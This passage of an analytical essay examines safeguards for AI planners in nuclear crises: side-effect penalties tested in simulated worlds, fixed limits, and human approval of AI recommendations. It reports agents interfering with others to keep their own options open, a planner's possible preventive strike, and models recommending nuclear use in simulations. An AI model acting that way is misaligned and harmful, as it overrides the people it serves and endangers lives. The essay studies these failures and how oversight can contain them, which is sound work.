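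The evidence that these penalties work comes from very simple simulated worlds. The most useful finding for a nuclear planner concerns tasks that require an irreversible step. In one game, a system collected coins, which disappeared when it took them, and could reach them faster by pushing boxes to places it could not move them back from. A system rewarded only for being able to return to the starting position lost that reward by collecting coins, so it pushed boxes against the walls as freely as a system with no safeguard. A system rewarded for being able to complete many possible future tasks went around the boxes. By analogy, a planner penalised only for making the original peace unreachable would face no further penalty after its first nuclear strike, so the penalty has to grow with the damage.

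The adversary can also remove options, so the penalty can become a motive for preventive war. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a system designed to keep future tasks possible took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. A planner with the same aim might attack a rival to stop it from building a bomb or hiding its missiles, since either would limit what the planner could do later.

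In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring options that would disappear anyway if the system followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere, but only in worlds where each action has only one possible result. In the restaurant, the exact version of the method never interfered. A version that used a neural network to approximate the calculation interfered in about 5 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent without the default policy.

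The default policy causes trouble if doing nothing would lead to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the system did nothing, so the system incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A planner convinced that its adversary is about to attack is in a similar position. Most of the options are already gone in its baseline, so its own strike seems to destroy very little. An exaggerated fear of attack therefore weakens the penalty when the planner is most inclined to strike.

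The planner can also misjudge which situations it can reach. In the 2018 experiments, systems learned reachability from experience and treated any situation they had never reached as unreachable. A planner trained in simulated crises that never ended in a settlement would therefore count no loss from a strike that made a settlement impossible. Simulations could easily lack settlements, since the models in Payne's tournament never chose any of the eight conciliatory options. The opposite error is just as harmful, because a planner that wrongly believes it can undo a blockade will incur little or no penalty for imposing one.

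Larger worlds make these errors more likely. The exact method ran out of memory on a game with three boxes and three coins, and the approximate version still caused about one side effect per game, compared with three for an unprotected system. A real crisis has far more possible situations than this game.

Someone must also choose β. The researchers tried a range of values and kept the ones that worked best, but nobody can test values that way for nuclear war. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the system runs, and provides formal guarantees on how often the system violates its limits. Such guarantees are more useful for a system that makes thousands of small decisions than for one where a single violation could start a war.

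### A limit that nobody can adjust

A designer can avoid much of this calculation by forbidding the action. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two guards that control software agents from outside the model. One grants each action only the privileges it needs, and the other blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Such a guard applies however confident the agent is, although someone still has to decide which actions are hard to reverse.

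The limit must also leave a margin for accidents. In Payne's games, an accident could move a nuclear-level action up by as many as three rungs, so a rule against choosing full nuclear war would not have prevented it. To prevent full nuclear war, the rule would have had to stop the models at least four rungs below it.

In the strike example, the simplest limit is a ban on striking in the first period. If waiting is safe and the true chance of success is 92 percent, the ban leaves the overconfident planner 7.5 better off. If waiting is dangerous, with a 15 percent chance that the adversary will attack first, the ban leaves it 8.9 worse off. A planner that would otherwise always strike at once therefore gains from the ban on average if fewer than about 46 percent of its crises are dangerous. A planner with accurate estimates would never benefit, because it would wait in the safe crises anyway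 and lose 8.9 in each dangerous one.

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about environmental risks. *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020) models an activity whose effects build up until they pass a tipping point, after which a catastrophe is more likely. The paper examines when it is worth imposing a cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed period, such as the four-year ban on genetically modified crops that Switzerland voted for in 2017.

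The cap is useless if the decision maker would notice immediately when it passed the tipping point. A rational decision maker already takes the danger into account, so the cap only delays worthwhile activity. But if the decision maker could pass the tipping point without noticing, it may plan to be careful later and then change its mind. A cap at the start can partly make up for this, and Martimort and Guillouet prove that it is worthwhile when the decision maker is unlikely to pass the tipping point early on. Escalation can have the same structure, since provocations add up and a planner may cross an adversary's red line without realising it.

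The cap's disadvantage is that it stays the same whatever people learn while it is in force. Rigid rules can also outlast the concerns behind them. Austria, for example, banned nuclear power in 1978, before greenhouse gases were a major worry.

A later version of the model adds decision makers who succeed one another and misjudge the danger. In Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, each newcomer ignores the evidence that nothing has gone wrong so far. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a line has already been crossed, and that crossing it brings a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each day. After ten quiet days, the chance that the line has been crossed falls to:

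0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ **13 percent**

A newcomer that still believes the figure is 30 percent or more sees less reason to hold back, because in this model further activity adds no danger once the tipping point has been passed. Guillouet and Martimort find that an early cap helps against this kind of fatalism if the tipping point, when not yet passed, is either very close or very far away. A language model consulted afresh each day could make the same mistake if nobody told it how long the peace had lasted.

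Their model is a weaker argument for capping an overconfident planner. In the model, decision makers who are too sure that they have not crossed the line are already too cautious, because they think they still have something to protect. The best rule for them may be a minimum level of activity instead of a maximum. The planner in the strike example instead overrates the success of a single irreversible act. A cap can restrain that planner, but whoever sets it has to know which way the planner tends to err.

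The model also assumes only one line to cross. A planner that has crossed one of an adversary's red lines can usually still cross another, so fatalism is even less justified in a crisis. Guillouet and Martimort expect that several thresholds would strengthen the case for early limits, and that institutions with long memories would need such limits less. Their paper, *Acting in the Darkness*, finds that when decision makers cannot observe past actions, their mistakes have only "minor consequences on welfare," which suggests that a rigid cap is not always worth its drawbacks.

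A fixed limit still has one clear advantage over the planner's own judgment because people can set it before the crisis. They have to estimate how often waiting will be dangerous, but they can do so without a deadline and argue about the answer. An adversary that knows about the limit and believes it will hold has less reason to fear a surprise attack, but it may also use the delay to hide its weapons or attack first.

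### A human who must agree

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that their statements differ considerably.

| State | What it has said | Where |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human stays "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022; treaty report, May 2026 |
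| United Kingdom | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Paper with the United States and United Kingdom, August 2022 |
| China | Humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint affirmation with the United States, November 2024 |
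| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role | Treaty report, 2026 |
| India | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control and urges other nuclear states to endorse it | Statement to the United Nations |

The word "informing" matters because an AI system can influence a decision without making it. The American, British and French promise covers preparing the decision as well as giving the order, whereas the US Congress's policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 mentions human action only in carrying out the president's decisions. Even the broader promise does not specify how much of an assessment a machine may write. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that scholars still disagree about what "meaningful human control" means. Russia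 opposes using the phrase in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition.

No agreement enforces these promises, and the nuclear-armed states are not negotiating one. RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, reports that all nine of these states voted against or abstained on a United Nations resolution about AI in nuclear command systems, which passed 118 to 9. In November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI).

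If the states keep their promises, how much a human adds depends on what the human knows independently of the AI. In the strike example, suppose an overconfident AI always recommends an immediate strike, while the true chance of success is 92 percent. A human who approves every recommendation gets an average of 1.2, the same as the AI alone. Now suppose the human reads the raw intelligence, judges correctly nine times in ten whether the adversary can retaliate, and refuses the strike when it seems able to. The average rises to 7.48. Waiting for an equally accurate report gave 6.98, because the delay lost 0.5. The human's independent reading therefore adds more than 6, and it would add far more if the loss from retaliation were much greater than 100.

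But the human can lose all of this benefit even if they read the raw intelligence. If they take the AI's 99.6 percent confidence as a starting point, they will approve the strike even after finding a warning sign, as the overconfident planner does, and the average falls back to 1.2. Evidence of this quality cannot change the human's decision if they start from any stated confidence above about 98.9 percent. The human should therefore settle on an estimate before seeing the AI's.

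The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, sets out minimum conditions for human control. Decision makers must know which assessments come from AI, be able to challenge their assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard them. Under these conditions, a human could reject the 99.6 percent figure, but would need sources or analysts that do not depend on the same system to get another one.

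Different people can rely on the same evidence and so share its errors. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers disagreed widely, but all of them relied on intelligence that had missed the tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba. More debate would not have revealed the warheads. An AI that combined every available source into one assessment could make such shared errors more common, because fewer people would look at the sources themselves.

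Asking a model the same question several times is an easy but partial check. Jensen and colleagues found that 78 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's recommendations to threaten or use nuclear weapons came on questions where it gave a non-nuclear answer in at least one other run. A human who required a nuclear recommendation in all five runs would have rejected that 78 percent. The check would not catch a mistake that the model repeats in every run.

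Time may be the hardest condition to meet. American and Chinese experts warn in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders could have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. Stanislav Petrov's rejection of a satellite warning in 1983 shows that an officer can overrule a machine when time is short, but it doesn't show that most officers would do the same.

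The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes talks on building automated "firebreaks" into these systems in advance. A firebreak that delayed a launch could give a human time to consult a separate source. But the delay is safe only if enough of the state's forces would survive an attack.
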